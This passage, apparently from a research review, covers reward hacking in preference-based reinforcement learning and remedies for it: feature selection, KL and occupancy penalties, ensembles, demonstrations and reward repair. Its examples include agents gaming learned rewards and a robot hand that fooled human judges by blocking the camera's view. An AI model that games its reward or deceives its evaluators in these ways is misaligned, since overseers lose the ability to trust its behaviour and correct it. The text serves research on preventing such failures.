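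Removing inputs that have no effect on the true reward, such as joint speeds, greatly improved the Reacher agent. This did not solve the feeding problem, where the misleading input was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which the reward model needs. For itch scratching, neither more data nor a larger network was enough, but performance rose sharply when the experimenters gave the reward model an input that showed directly whether the robot had scratched.

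A larger network sometimes made the learned reward less accurate for the behaviour that the agent settled into. In one comparison, Tien and colleagues measured the EPIC distance between the learned and true rewards. The larger network was closer to the true reward on the data used to train the reward model, at 0.210 against 0.233, but further from it on the agent's final behaviour, at 0.707 against 0.598. Choosing the network that fit the data better would therefore have meant choosing the one that was less accurate on that behaviour.

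Tien and colleagues also tried collecting new comparisons during training. They started with the original data and added to it over 50 rounds. In each round, they took ten runs from the latest policy, compared them with one another and with the original runs, and continued training the reward model and the agent. The reward model's test error stayed very low, but the agent's true reward and success rate stayed poor.

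This conflicts with the Atari result, where continued feedback removed persistent exploits. Tien and colleagues describe their experiment as preliminary, and they did not work out why the new comparisons failed to help. The experiment does show that comparing old and new behaviour directly is not always enough, even when every label agrees with the true reward. For example, an itch-scratching reward model that has trouble representing a scratch might only replace one misleading feature with another.

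HalfCheetah, the simulated runner, was an exception. With at least 7,140 comparisons, the learned reward roughly matched the true one. The agent still had some weakness with the largest dataset, which Tien and colleagues attribute to reinforcement learning. The reward model for this task receives forward speed, the main term in the true reward, as an input.

### Rewarding a step towards the goal

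The agent in Montezuma's Revenge had reached a ladder that is useful only for getting to the key. Marklund and colleagues argue that reward learning tends to reward such intermediate steps as if they were goals, because people judge a clip partly by what they expect to happen next.

A state's *reward* is how good it is to be there now, while its *value* also includes the rewards that a good policy can expect to collect afterwards. The standard method assumes that people compare clips by reward alone. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people also count the value of the state in which each clip ends, the fitted reward equals the value plus a constant, provided that each comparison shows two single steps from the same starting state and enough comparisons link all the states. With longer clips, the fitted reward becomes a mixture of reward and value.

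One might hope that this is harmless, since a reward for progress could guide the agent along the route a person would take. Their counterexample has three states:

- In the *common state*, the reward is 0. An agent that tries to move on succeeds with a small probability ε at each step.
- In the *intermediate state*, the reward is −1. The agent can stay there or move on to the goal.
- At the *goal*, the reward is M. The agent then returns to the common state.

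With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, an agent that always moves on spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, one in the intermediate state and one at the goal. It earns 99 points every 102 steps, or 0.97 per step, which is the highest possible average. An agent that stays in the intermediate state earns the lowest, −1 per step.

Value here is how much better the future is than this average. The formulas in the extended version of the paper (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) give the second row below. The third row mixes 95 per cent reward with 5 per cent value.

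| | Common state | Intermediate state | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | −1 | 100 |
| Value, relative to the common state | 0 | 97.1 | 99.0 |
| Mixed proxy reward | 0 | 3.9 | 99.95 |

Under the proxy, an agent that stays in the intermediate state earns 3.9 per step, while an agent that keeps moving earns (3.9 + 99.95)/102 = 1.02. The best policy for the proxy is therefore the worst for the true reward, even though the proxy looks accurate because its reward for the goal is still about 25 times that for the intermediate state. This happens when value makes up just over 2 per cent of the mixture.

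The result depends on how hard it is to return to the goal. If M is 20 and ε is 1/15, a full cycle takes 17 steps on average. With a proxy reward of 1 in the intermediate state, moving on earns (1 + 20)/17 = 1.24 per step and staying earns 1, so the agent still moves on. The danger is greatest when the agent can rarely return to the goal but can stay just short of it. In this set-up, completing the level in Montezuma's Revenge ends the game, but the agent can stay on the ladder indefinitely.

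Marklund and colleagues describe a hypothetical AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. If the learned reward gives credit each time a patient resists a compulsion for a minute, the therapist can keep earning reward by repeating short exercises, but it would earn no more from a patient who was cured and left.

People's answers would not cause this problem if they measured how much worse each action was than the best available action. Staying in the intermediate state would then score about −2 and moving on would score 0, so the best policy would remain the same. However, Marklund and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Knox and colleagues in which agents did poorly when the learned reward only approximated this measure.

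The contractors in Ibarz and colleagues' experiments rewarded means as well as ends, even though their instructions told them to judge only the visible outcome. In Pong and Breakout, they prioritised hitting the ball over scoring, so the agent could sometimes gain by dropping the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they penalised deaths, which the game's score does not, and the agent became passive. These cases support the general argument, but the theorem about slight mixing covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues also expect their exact definition of a mixture to be too narrow for real learned rewards.

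### How true reward rises and falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI measured how much a language model can optimise a learned reward before the true reward falls. They needed far more comparisons than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the true reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained and tested smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the labelled pairs. Finally, they optimised a language model against each smaller reward model, using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning.

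They measured the amount of optimisation by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* (KL), which compares the trained policy π with the starting policy π₀:

KL = Σ π(y) ln[π(y) / π₀(y)]

The sum runs over all possible answers y. The KL is zero when the two policies are the same. If the starting policy gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each and the trained policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the KL is 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2 = 0.37. For best-of-n sampling, the KL is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for n = 1,000.

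Writing d for the square root of the KL, Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit the true reward well:

- best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

The starting policy has a true reward of zero by definition. The coefficients α and β are positive and are fitted separately for each method. They depend on factors such as the size of the reward model. α roughly sets the early gain, and β the later loss.

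The peak is where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n sampling, the slope is α − 2βd, so

d* = α / (2β) and R(d*) = α² / (4β).

The reward is back to zero at d = α/β, twice the distance of the peak and four times its KL.

For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β ln d − β. Setting it to zero gives ln d* = α/β − 1, so

d* = exp(α/β − 1) and R(d*) = βd*.

In this case, the reward returns to zero at d = exp(α/β), where the distance is e ≈ 2.72 times its value at the peak and the KL is about 7.4 times its value there. Both curves bend downwards throughout, so the turning point of each is a maximum.

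With invented coefficients of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the true reward under best-of-n sampling peaks at 1, when d = 2 (a KL of 4) and the system chooses among about 147 answers. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, also invented, the true reward under reinforcement learning peaks at about 1.8, when d = e^1.5 ≈ 4.5 (a KL of about 20).

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the true reward up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to the start of optimisation, where it implies that the true reward rises infinitely steeply.

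Larger reward models and more comparisons both produced higher peaks. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation but reached its peak at almost the same KL. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n sampling to achieve a similar change in reward, so one KL limit would not suit both methods.

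The fall in true reward shows that the errors were not just independent, normally distributed noise, which would slow the rise but not reverse it. But the "true" reward was itself the score from a reward model, so the experiment measured how far one reward model departs from another. It cannot show how people would have judged the final answers. The curves are specific to language models that give a single answer, and the study did not test them on agents that act over many steps.

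*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended the work to methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model. It measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers. The reinforcement learning formula fitted these results too, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. But a quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the results do not show that the logarithmic form is the right one.

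### How much optimisation the comparisons can support

The 2022 study found no clean rule for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their theoretical model, each possible answer has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ. Someone compares M pairs of answers, and a policy may then move a KL of at most K from its starting point. Its average gain can be no larger than

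σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the probability that a given answer is suitable for the prompt. The term with M follows from the number of answers that people have seen. M comparisons can include at most 2M answers, and the policy has no information about the rest. The best of N normally distributed rewards increases only with the square root of ln N, so each further comparison adds less than the one before.

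If p = 1, then 1,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.9σ and a million allow at most 5.4σ, so a thousand times as many comparisons raise the limit by less than 40 per cent. With 1,000 comparisons, increasing the KL above 7.6 does not raise the limit any further, and Aouad and colleagues warn that doing so risks over-optimisation.

They tested the rule with up to 300,000 comparisons, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. The smaller reward models had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The predicted growth with √(ln M) explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation and fitted better than growth in proportion to M or √M. This is useful evidence for choosing a KL limit, with the same reservation as before about replacing people with a model. The theory also assumes that people choose the pairs without knowing which answers are good, and that a comparison reveals nothing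 about other, similar answers, although real reward models do generalise to similar answers, whether correctly or not.

### Penalties for moving away from the starting policy

The most common remedy in RLHF is to reduce the reward by a penalty proportional to the KL divergence. The worked example from Gans used this penalty, with λ setting its size.

The proxy reward can't be used to choose the KL penalty weight λ, because it keeps rising as λ falls. In their reinforcement learning experiments, Gao and colleagues found that the true reward depended only on the KL that the policy had reached, regardless of the penalty. A penalty therefore had the same effect on true reward as stopping training early. At a given KL, it produced a higher proxy reward but no measurable gain in true reward. They caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

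KL divergence measures how much a policy has changed, regardless of whether the change is harmful. A small, targeted change can alter behaviour substantially at a low KL, and harmless changes in wording can produce a high KL. In an online discussion of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, one of the researchers said that they had used KL mainly because earlier work had.

### Ensembles and pessimism

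Averaging several reward models can remove large random errors, as it did in McKinney and colleagues' divided grid. A *pessimistic* reward also lowers the score of behaviour the models disagree about. Suppose five models rate a familiar action at 9, 10, 10, 10 and 11, and an unfamiliar one at −5, 8, 12, 20 and 30. The averages are 10 and 13, so an agent that maximises the average takes the unfamiliar action. If it uses the lowest rating instead, it compares 9 with −5 and takes the familiar one.

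Aouad and colleagues cite studies by Coste, Eisenstein, Huang and their colleagues, published between 2023 and 2025, as evidence that ensembles and pessimistic adjustments can reduce over-optimisation. But neither method detects a mistake that all the models share. In the feeding data, the spoon approaches from the front almost every time. Five networks trained on that data could easily all give a high reward to a spoon behind the head, and even the lowest of their ratings would then be too high.

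Pessimism also depends on what the data contains. Aouad and colleagues describe a 2023 result by Zhu and colleagues for rewards that are linear in known features. A policy trained on the ordinary best-fitting reward can fail where a pessimistic one succeeds, provided that the data meets a coverage condition. An exploit can leave a gap in that coverage. In the orchard where every clip shows 8, 9 or 10 apples, a pessimistic reward model would mark down everything from 0 to 7 as unfamiliar. This would protect the next agent from unknown mistakes, but the agent would still take eight apples, which is already known to be bad.

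### Penalising changes in where the agent goes

A KL penalty on an agent's actions can also miss the consequences of a single decision. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore propose to compare *occupancy measures*, which give the share of time that a policy spends in each state and takes each action there. They measure the difference by the χ² (chi-squared) divergence:

χ² = Σ (new share)² / (reference share) − 1

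Suppose a robot's reference policy opens a cellar door at the start of 1 per cent of its 1,000-step runs, and the reward model scores the cellar far too highly. One new policy always opens the door but otherwise acts like the reference policy. Another changes every action slightly, with a KL divergence of 0.01 per step, but visits the same places as often as the reference policy does.

| New policy | KL of its actions, summed over the run | χ² between occupancy measures |
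|---|---|---|
| Always opens the door | 4.6 | about 99 |
| Changes every action slightly | 10 | about 0.02 |

The usual penalty is larger for the harmless policy than for the policy that spends every run in the cellar. The occupancy penalty is almost zero for the harmless policy and very large for the cellar policy.

Laidlaw and colleagues also derive a guarantee. Let r be the correlation between proxy and true reward under the reference policy, and let σ_R̃ and σ_R be their standard deviations there. Then

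(gain in true reward) / σ_R ≥ (1/r) × [(gain in proxy reward) / σ_R̃ − √((1 − r²) χ²)].

When both rewards are measured in standard deviations, the proxy equals r times the true reward plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with the true reward under the reference policy. A new policy can raise the proxy through either part, but the remainder can contribute at most √((1 − r²) χ²), so any gain beyond that must come from the true reward.

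Gans's example with three answers shows how the bound behaves. The correlation is 0.88, and the KL penalty λ determines each policy.

| λ | χ² | Lowest change in true value that the bound allows | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.36 | +0.056 | +0.081 |
| 0.035 | 0.94 | +0.087 | +0.119 |
| 0.01 | 2.89 | +0.039 | +0.041 |
| towards 0 | 49 | −0.373 | −0.343 |

In this example, a designer who maximised the guaranteed gain would stop close to the best policy. But calculating the bound requires r and σ_R, which depend on the true reward. The guarantee also covers only behaviour that the reference policy sometimes shows. χ² is infinite for any policy that does something the reference never does, whether that behaviour is an exploit or a better solution.

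Laidlaw and colleagues found that the occupancy penalty limited reward hacking better than a penalty on actions in their traffic, pandemic, insulin-dosing and language-model experiments. When a language model gives one answer to a prompt it cannot influence, the occupancy and action distributions are effectively the same, so any advantage there comes from using χ² instead of KL. χ² increases much faster than KL when a rare answer becomes common.

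An occupancy penalty needs an estimate of how far the agent's behaviour has moved, and the agent can exploit errors in that estimate too. Tien and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish the reward model's training data from the behaviour of an agent that had optimised the learned reward. They used it to estimate the KL divergence between the two and subtracted a multiple of this estimate from the reward. None of the four penalty sizes they tried helped, and performance got worse, apparently because the agent had found ways to exploit the classifier. They had trained the classifier beforehand and did not update it. Laidlaw and colleagues keep retraining theirs as the policy changes, which gives the agent less time to exploit any one mistake.

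### When people misjudge what they see

All of these remedies assume that the comparisons are right about the behaviour they cover. OpenAI's 2017 announcement of learning from human preferences describes a case where they were wrong. A simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that, to the people comparing the clips, it appeared to be grasping it.

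A reward model that predicted these people's answers perfectly would still reward the trick. The models in an ensemble trained on the same answers would all give it a high reward, and a pessimistic reward would stop penalising it as unfamiliar once it had appeared in enough clips. Continued feedback removed the persistent exploits in the Atari games, but here people would keep approving the trick. A penalty for leaving the reference policy might make the trick less common, but it would also discourage a new and genuine way of grasping.

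OpenAI's researchers dealt with the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. That worked because someone had noticed the trick and knew what information the judges lacked. The experiments by Gao and by Aouad and their colleagues could not reveal this kind of deception, because the model that judged the answers also defined the true reward.

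## Choosing which trajectories to compare

People can correct a reward model only on behaviour they are shown, and their time is limited. Ibarz and colleagues estimated labelling time using a rate of 750 answers an hour. At that rate, the 6,800 comparisons in one of their longest Atari runs would take about nine hours. Researchers disagree about which clips people should compare.

One view is that people should compare clips close to what the agent does now. A few hundred comparisons can't make a reward model accurate everywhere, and the next policy update depends mostly on how the model scores the agent's current behaviour and small variations on it. Errors in scoring other behaviour do no harm until the agent starts to behave that way, and people can correct them then if they are still comparing clips.

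The other view is that the clips should cover a wide range of behaviour. Training changes the policy, so a reward model that is accurate only for the policy's current behaviour may be wrong later in training. If the reward model scores a behaviour too low, that behaviour may never appear in the agent's clips again. McKinney and colleagues also found that an agent trained from scratch may need guidance that a skilled agent's clips do not provide.

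Whether comparisons of similar behaviour are enough depends on how much the agent's behaviour can change between one batch of questions and the next, and on whether a series of small improvements leads to the behaviour that people want. Such comparisons can bring the orchard agent down from eight apples to five, but they can't teach it a long detour whose first steps earn no reward.

### Choosing pairs on which reward models disagree

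Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models to try to find informative pairs of clips for people to compare. The system draws many pairs from the agent's recent clips, and each model predicts which clip a person will prefer. The system then shows people the pairs for which the predictions vary most across the models.

Suppose three models predict that the first clip in a pair will be preferred, with probabilities of 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95. The variance of these predictions is about 0.002. For another pair, the predictions are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, with a variance of about 0.107. The system would choose the second pair, because any answer will contradict at least one model's prediction.

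Christiano and colleagues called choosing comparisons by disagreement between reward models a crude approximation and found that it impaired performance on some tasks. They would have preferred to choose comparisons by the expected value of the information in the answer. Ibarz and colleagues also tried using disagreement in their Atari experiments. It did no better than choosing clips uniformly at random and slowed reward model updates, so they used a single model and random clips.

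Disagreement can be a poor guide because it measures uncertainty about the answer, not how much the answer would help the agent. The models may disagree most about two odd ways of falling over that the agent won't repeat. They can also all make the same mistake, as the straight-line models in the orchard did about taking no apples, and the system is then unlikely to ask about it.

### Comparing only recent behaviour

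Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that these selection methods work less well than hoped because they often pick clips of things the agent no longer does. The problem mainly affects *off-policy* algorithms, which store old experience and learn from it repeatedly, so a clip may show behaviour that the agent gave up long ago. On-policy algorithms, such as those Christiano and colleagues used, take their clips from current behaviour.

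In their first demonstration, Hu and colleagues trained an agent to cross a square from one corner area to the opposite corner. It received only eight comparisons of five-step clips, labelled by the agent's distance from the goal. They compared random selection, selection by disagreement and selection from the latest trajectories. Random and disagreement-based selection often chose clips from parts of the square that the current policy did not visit, and the agent learned best from recent clips.

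They also give a bound on the error in an agent's estimates of value, averaged over the states and actions that its current policy visits:

average value error ≤ ε / (1 − γ) + α

Here ε is the average error of the learned reward on those visits, γ is the discount factor, and α is the error the learning algorithm adds when it estimates value from the learned reward. With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.01 and α = 0, the error in value is at most 1. Reward errors in places the policy never visits do not appear in the formula. But the bound covers only the agent's current policy, and to improve that policy, the agent also has to judge actions it rarely takes.

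The full method makes three changes to PEBBLE, a widely used off-policy algorithm:

1. It chooses clips at random from a small store of the latest trajectories, ten of them in most tasks, whereas PEBBLE's store holds 100.
2. It takes half of each training batch for the policy from the same recent trajectories, so that the agent learns most where people have just given their judgements.
3. It cuts each compared pair into 20 shorter pairs with the same answer, which gives the reward model more examples.

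Hu and colleagues tested it on six walking, running and standing tasks and three tasks with a robot arm. A program answered the questions using the true reward. PEBBLE and SURF, a later variant that also trains on guessed answers, chose pairs based on how much three reward models disagreed. The table gives average true scores over five runs for some of the tasks.

| Task and number of comparisons | PEBBLE | SURF | Hu and colleagues' method | Agent trained on the true reward |
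|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking, 100 | 389 | 611 | 803 | 949 |
| Walker, running, 100 | 234 | 400 | 468 | 832 |
| Cheetah, running, 100 | 521 | 462 | 653 | 812 |
| Quadruped, running, 1,000 | 410 | 431 | 496 | 660 |
| Humanoid, standing, 10,000 | 385 | 333 | 467 | 503 |
| Unlocking a door, 2,000 (% success) | 74 | 51 | 80 | 100 |

The method had the highest average of the three on every task, but some of the gaps are small compared with the variation between runs. For the running walker, its average was only 67 higher than SURF's, and the standard deviations were 153 for this method and 144 for SURF.

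The table can't show how much of the gain came from the choice of clips, because the method also changed two other things. Hu and colleagues therefore made only one change to PEBBLE, choosing recent clips, and performance on the walker and cheetah tasks improved considerably. When they drew 20 or 50 per cent of the questions from the whole store of past experience, the agent learned less from the same number of answers.

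These results are good evidence against asking for comparisons of stale behaviour. They are weaker evidence against broad coverage, because the wider store held only the same agent's older and mostly worse attempts, with no demonstrations or clips from a better policy. The tasks also suit the near-policy approach, since a robot that runs slightly faster earns slightly more reward, and a series of small improvements leads to a good gait.

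Even with this method, the agent's behaviour needed some variety. Performance suffered when Hu and colleagues removed the part of the learning algorithm that encourages varied actions. They also note that clips from a very small store tend to be similar, which makes the pairs less informative, and they used stores of 30 or 60 trajectories for the robot-arm tasks. If an agent had settled completely on one exploit, its latest ten trajectories would be nearly identical, and comparing them would yield almost no information.

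### Adding demonstrations

Ibarz and colleagues identified this problem in the Atari games. They addressed it by starting from recordings of an expert playing three to nine games of each title.

The agent first learns to imitate the expert recordings, which then stay in its training data while it learns from comparisons of its own play. In one version, the system also pairs each clip in the first batch of comparisons with a random clip of the expert and records the expert's clip as the better one. A first batch of 500 comparisons contains 1,000 clips, so it yields 1,000 extra comparisons without more human labelling.

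The table shows average scores from runs with 6,800 simulated comparisons. The third column includes the automatic comparisons with the expert.

| Game | Expert player | Comparisons only | Comparisons and demonstrations | True score and demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | No progress | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | No progress | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q*bert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
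| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 1,930 |

In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, an agent without demonstrations hardly ever scored, so almost every comparison was a tie and no rule for choosing clips could have helped much. With demonstrations, the agent reached places from which it could score, and people could then compare a success with a failure. A fifth of the recordings, typically a single game, was enough for a significant improvement.

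Demonstrations limit the agent when the expert is poor. In Enduro, the agent did better without them. In Breakout, the automatic comparisons reduced the score because they always recorded the expert's play as better, even though the expert never used the best strategy, which is to tunnel through the bricks and let the ball bounce around behind them.

When Ibarz and colleagues added demonstrations, both the imitation and the comparisons changed, so the table does not separate their effects. The automatic comparisons alone are a cleaner test, and they improved results in Private Eye, Montezuma's Revenge and Hero, which is also hard to explore. In Private Eye, adding ordinary comparisons to imitation made the agent much worse unless the automatic ones were included too. Asking for comparisons between two clips of the expert, to cover more of the game, did not change performance. Comparing the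 expert with the agent seems to have helped more than wider coverage alone.

Rewarding attempts to explore can't easily replace demonstrations. In experiments by Ibarz and colleagues, contractors tended to prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. The researchers found that this created "reward pits", where the agent repeated a fruitless behaviour because people had once encouraged it.

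### Showing people hypothetical behaviour

Reddy and colleagues do not wait for the agent to produce a useful clip. Their method first trains a model of the environment, which predicts what will happen after each action. It then constructs trajectories in that model and shows them to a person, who labels them with rewards instead of comparing two clips. Four criteria determine which trajectories it constructs:

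- high predicted reward, which can expose behaviour that the reward model overrates
- low predicted reward, which can expose behaviour that it underrates
- strong disagreement among several reward models
- a large difference from the trajectories already labelled

The method also favours trajectories that are plausible under the model of the environment, since people would learn little from judging impossible ones. In the train driver example, it could construct a situation where the two possible rewards differ, without waiting for the agent to encounter one. It also lets people judge a crash without anyone crashing a vehicle.

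Reddy and colleagues tested this with simulated users on handwritten digit recognition, a simple navigation task and a car-racing video game. The learned rewards worked better than those from earlier methods when the agent started in situations unlike those in training. The case for the approach is strongest where real exploration is dangerous or slow, but it needs an accurate model of the environment. If the data for that model did not include the far half of a maze, the constructed trajectories cannot reliably represent it.

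### Sampling rewards that might be true

*Posterior sampling* widens coverage by running policies that would be best if some plausible reward were the true one. Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, apply it to a learner that starts with an existing set of comparisons and can then collect more. The learner keeps a probability distribution over possible rewards and another over how the environment responds to actions. In each round, it

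1. draws two possible rewards at random from the first distribution, and two possible environments from the second,
2. works out the best policy for each pair of reward and environment,
3. runs each policy once and asks which of the two trajectories is better, and
4. updates both distributions with the results.

At the end, it returns the best policy for the most probable reward and environment.

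In the orchard, the flexible reward model gave a reward of 2 for taking eight apples and 0 for taking any number from 0 to 7, so the agent always took eight. Suppose the learner instead treats each of the eight unseen rewards as a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. In a random draw, at least one of them exceeds 2 with probability 1 − 0.841⁸ = 0.75. About three in four policies trained on such draws will therefore take a number of apples that nobody has judged yet, and people will soon compare, for example, five apples with eight. As the answers arrive, the distributions narrow and the learner stops trying numbers that people dislike.

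The method also allows for unreliable answers in the existing data. One parameter, β, describes how consistently the judge chooses the trajectory that they score higher. If the judge's scores for two trajectories differ by 2, the judge chooses the higher-scoring one with probability 0.5 at β = 0, 0.73 at β = 0.5 and 0.88 at β = 1. Another parameter describes how well the judge knows the true reward. A learner that overestimated either parameter would become too certain of its initial estimates and stop exploring too early.

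Agnihotri and colleagues prove a bound on the final policy's expected shortfall that shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of rounds, so four times as many rounds halve the bound. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions and a reward that is linear in known features. They also report that a practical approximation outperformed existing methods on simulated tasks and image generation. However, the objective counts only the quality of the final policy and ignores any harm done during the search, so it suits simulators better than settings such as hospitals.

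### Repairing a proxy reward

The methods so far learn the reward from people's judgements alone. Designers often have a proxy reward that is mostly right and fails in a few places. Preference-Based Reward Repair, the method in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keeps such a proxy and learns a correction g:

repaired reward = proxy reward + g

It also needs a reference policy, which doesn't have to be good and might come from simple rules or a few demonstrations. The procedure repeats in a cycle.

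1. A policy trains on the current repaired reward. In the first round, g is zero, so this policy exploits the original proxy.
2. The system runs this policy and the reference policy several times each.
3. People compare every trajectory of one policy with every trajectory of the other.
4. A neural network learns g afresh from all the comparisons so far, and the cycle repeats.

When a policy finds an exploit, its trajectories offer too little contrast to compare. The third step addresses this by making every comparison between a trajectory that uses the exploit and one that doesn't, until the policy stops using it.

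Contrast alone does not give a good correction. Suppose the agent chooses once among four options. A is the exploit, the reference policy always chooses B, and people have compared A with B and preferred B. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Option | True reward | Proxy reward | After an ordinary correction | After a downward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, the exploit | 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
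| B, the reference | 4 | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| C | 8 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| D | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The ordinary preference loss depends only on the difference between the rewards of A and B. If training adjusts each option separately, it lowers A and raises B by the same amount, here 5. The next agent then chooses B and merely copies the reference. If training instead lowers A by 10 and leaves B unchanged, the difference is the same, so both corrections give a probability of 0.95 that people prefer B. But C now has the highest reward, so the next agent finds the best option after one comparison.

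The method therefore adds two terms to the ordinary loss:

loss = preference loss
 + λ₁ × average of [g(first)² + g(second)²] over pairs that the proxy ranks correctly
 + λ₂ × average of g(preferred)² over pairs that the proxy ranks wrongly

Here g(first) is the discounted sum of the corrections along the first trajectory. The λ₁ term penalises changes on pairs that the original proxy already ranks as people do. The λ₂ term penalises changes to the reward of the trajectory that people preferred, so the correction mostly lowers the reward of the one they rejected. Both weights shrink as correctly ranked pairs accumulate, so the ordinary loss can then raise proxy rewards that were too low.

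### Watering tomatoes

The paper shows the effect in a version of the tomato-watering gridworld. The robot earns true reward the first time it visits each of nine tomatoes. The proxy also rewards it for standing at a sprinkler, from which all the tomatoes look watered. A robot trained on the proxy goes to the sprinkler and stays there. The reference policy waters only three tomatoes.

In the early rounds, people nearly always prefer the reference policy's trajectories. The ordinary loss then raises the reward for the few states that policy visits, without any evidence that they are better than the states with the other tomatoes, which neither policy has visited. The next agent heads for the same three tomatoes and never explores the right-hand side of the grid.

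With the added terms, the comparisons mainly reduce the reward at the sprinkler. The other tomatoes keep the positive reward that the designers originally gave them, so the next agent has a reason to water them. The reward remains *optimistic*, meaning that behaviour nobody has judged keeps a reward at least as high as it should be. If some of that behaviour turns out to be another exploit, the agent will try it, people will compare it with the reference, and the correction will lower its reward.

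A rival method also learned a correction to the proxy, but it used the ordinary loss and compared the current policy's trajectories only with one another, choosing pairs on which its models disagreed. All of these trajectories went to the sprinkler, and people preferred those that passed more tomatoes on the way. The reward for that route rose, the next agent took it again, and the tomatoes in the top half of the grid stayed unvisited. The near-policy approach is weakest in cases like this, where none of the small variations on the exploit shows the better behaviour.

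The paper tested the repair method on this grid and on the traffic, pandemic and insulin tasks. A program with access to the true reward supplied the comparisons. Each round used 361 comparisons for the grid and for traffic, 1,521 for insulin and 6,241 for the pandemic. The alternatives included learning a reward from scratch, repairing the proxy in other ways and holding the agent close to the reference policy. Over nine runs, the method significantly outperformed every alternative that used comparisons on three tasks, in at least one round of each. In traffic, no alternative significantly outperformed it once comparisons had begun. Its policies also outperformed the reference policy in all four tasks.

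Both the new loss and the method of choosing pairs contributed. With the ordinary loss, performance was lower and less stable in all four tasks. With the new loss but other ways of choosing pairs, the agent needed more comparisons in every task except traffic. When half the pairs came from within the current policy, early results were worse in the grid and pandemic tasks, although the pandemic agent eventually did better than with the standard method.

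A randomly initialised reference policy worked about as well as the usual one, which suggests that the reference is useful mainly because it does something other than the exploit. The choice of proxy matters more than the choice of reference. When the experimenters replaced the proxy with a random neural network, the method did not reach near-optimal performance on the grid, because the random network had no useful optimism for the correction to preserve. The method still worked, though more slowly, with a proxy that wrongly penalised three of the nine tomatoes.

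Comparisons were harder to judge in these experiments than in most. The program compared whole runs of 100 to 300 steps by their total reward, except in the insulin task, where the system cut each run into three. A person watching 300 steps of traffic would make more mistakes than the program. On the tomato grid, slightly noisier answers did no harm, but performance fell when the noise doubled. Doubling the noise lowers a 90 per cent chance of judging a pair correctly to 75 per cent.

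Fresh agents trained on the repaired rewards did nearly as well as possible in the traffic, pandemic and insulin tasks, so these rewards avoided the relearning failures that McKinney and colleagues describe. However, performance in the insulin task got worse with much longer training. The repair had removed the exploits that agents found within the original training time, but agents trained for longer evidently found others.

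### Whether more rounds are enough

If further training exposes new exploits, designers can collect comparisons of those too. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied this process in language models with simulated feedback, repeatedly retraining the reward model on new comparisons and optimising the policy again. Over-optimisation tended to decrease with each round, but so did the gains in performance. Restarting each round from the original model was reliable but limited how far the policy could develop. With other starting points, the policy often failed to recover from early over-optimisation.

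The bound from Aouad and colleagues may help explain the shrinking gains. When every answer is suitable for the prompt, going from 1,000 comparisons to 2,000 raises the bound by only 0.17 standard deviations. But the bound does not account for later rounds drawing their answers from an improved policy, so it may understate what those rounds can add.

More rounds can also make an agent worse for a while. On the tomato grid, the paper on reward repair trained agents on a reward learned from scratch. The pairs came from the agent's and the reference policy's trajectories and were chosen by disagreement. After 1,800 comparisons, the data contained many pairs in which the trajectory that visited more tomatoes was better. The reward model had learned to reward every entry into a tomato cell instead of only the first, and the agent stayed at a single tomato. Its performance rose and fell as comparisons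 accumulated. Designers without access to the true reward would not know which round to stop at.

Reward repair can stop too early. In the example with four options, suppose that D is really worth 10 instead of 2. After the first correction, the agent chooses C. People prefer C to the reference option B, the proxy already ranks that pair correctly, and the added terms discourage any further change. Every later round repeats the same comparison, so nobody sees D. The paper proves that, once the policy stops changing, it is at least as good as the reference, provided that the answers contain no errors and measure how far each trajectory fell short of the best possible behaviour. This guarantee is very weak when the reference policy is random.

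A variant of the method would escape this problem by sometimes comparing two other policies, the pair whose relative merit is most uncertain given the data. For rewards that are linear in known features, the paper proves that the variant's losses grow no faster than those of an earlier exploration method, up to a constant factor. Finding those two policies took too much computation in the larger tasks, so the main experiments left this step out.
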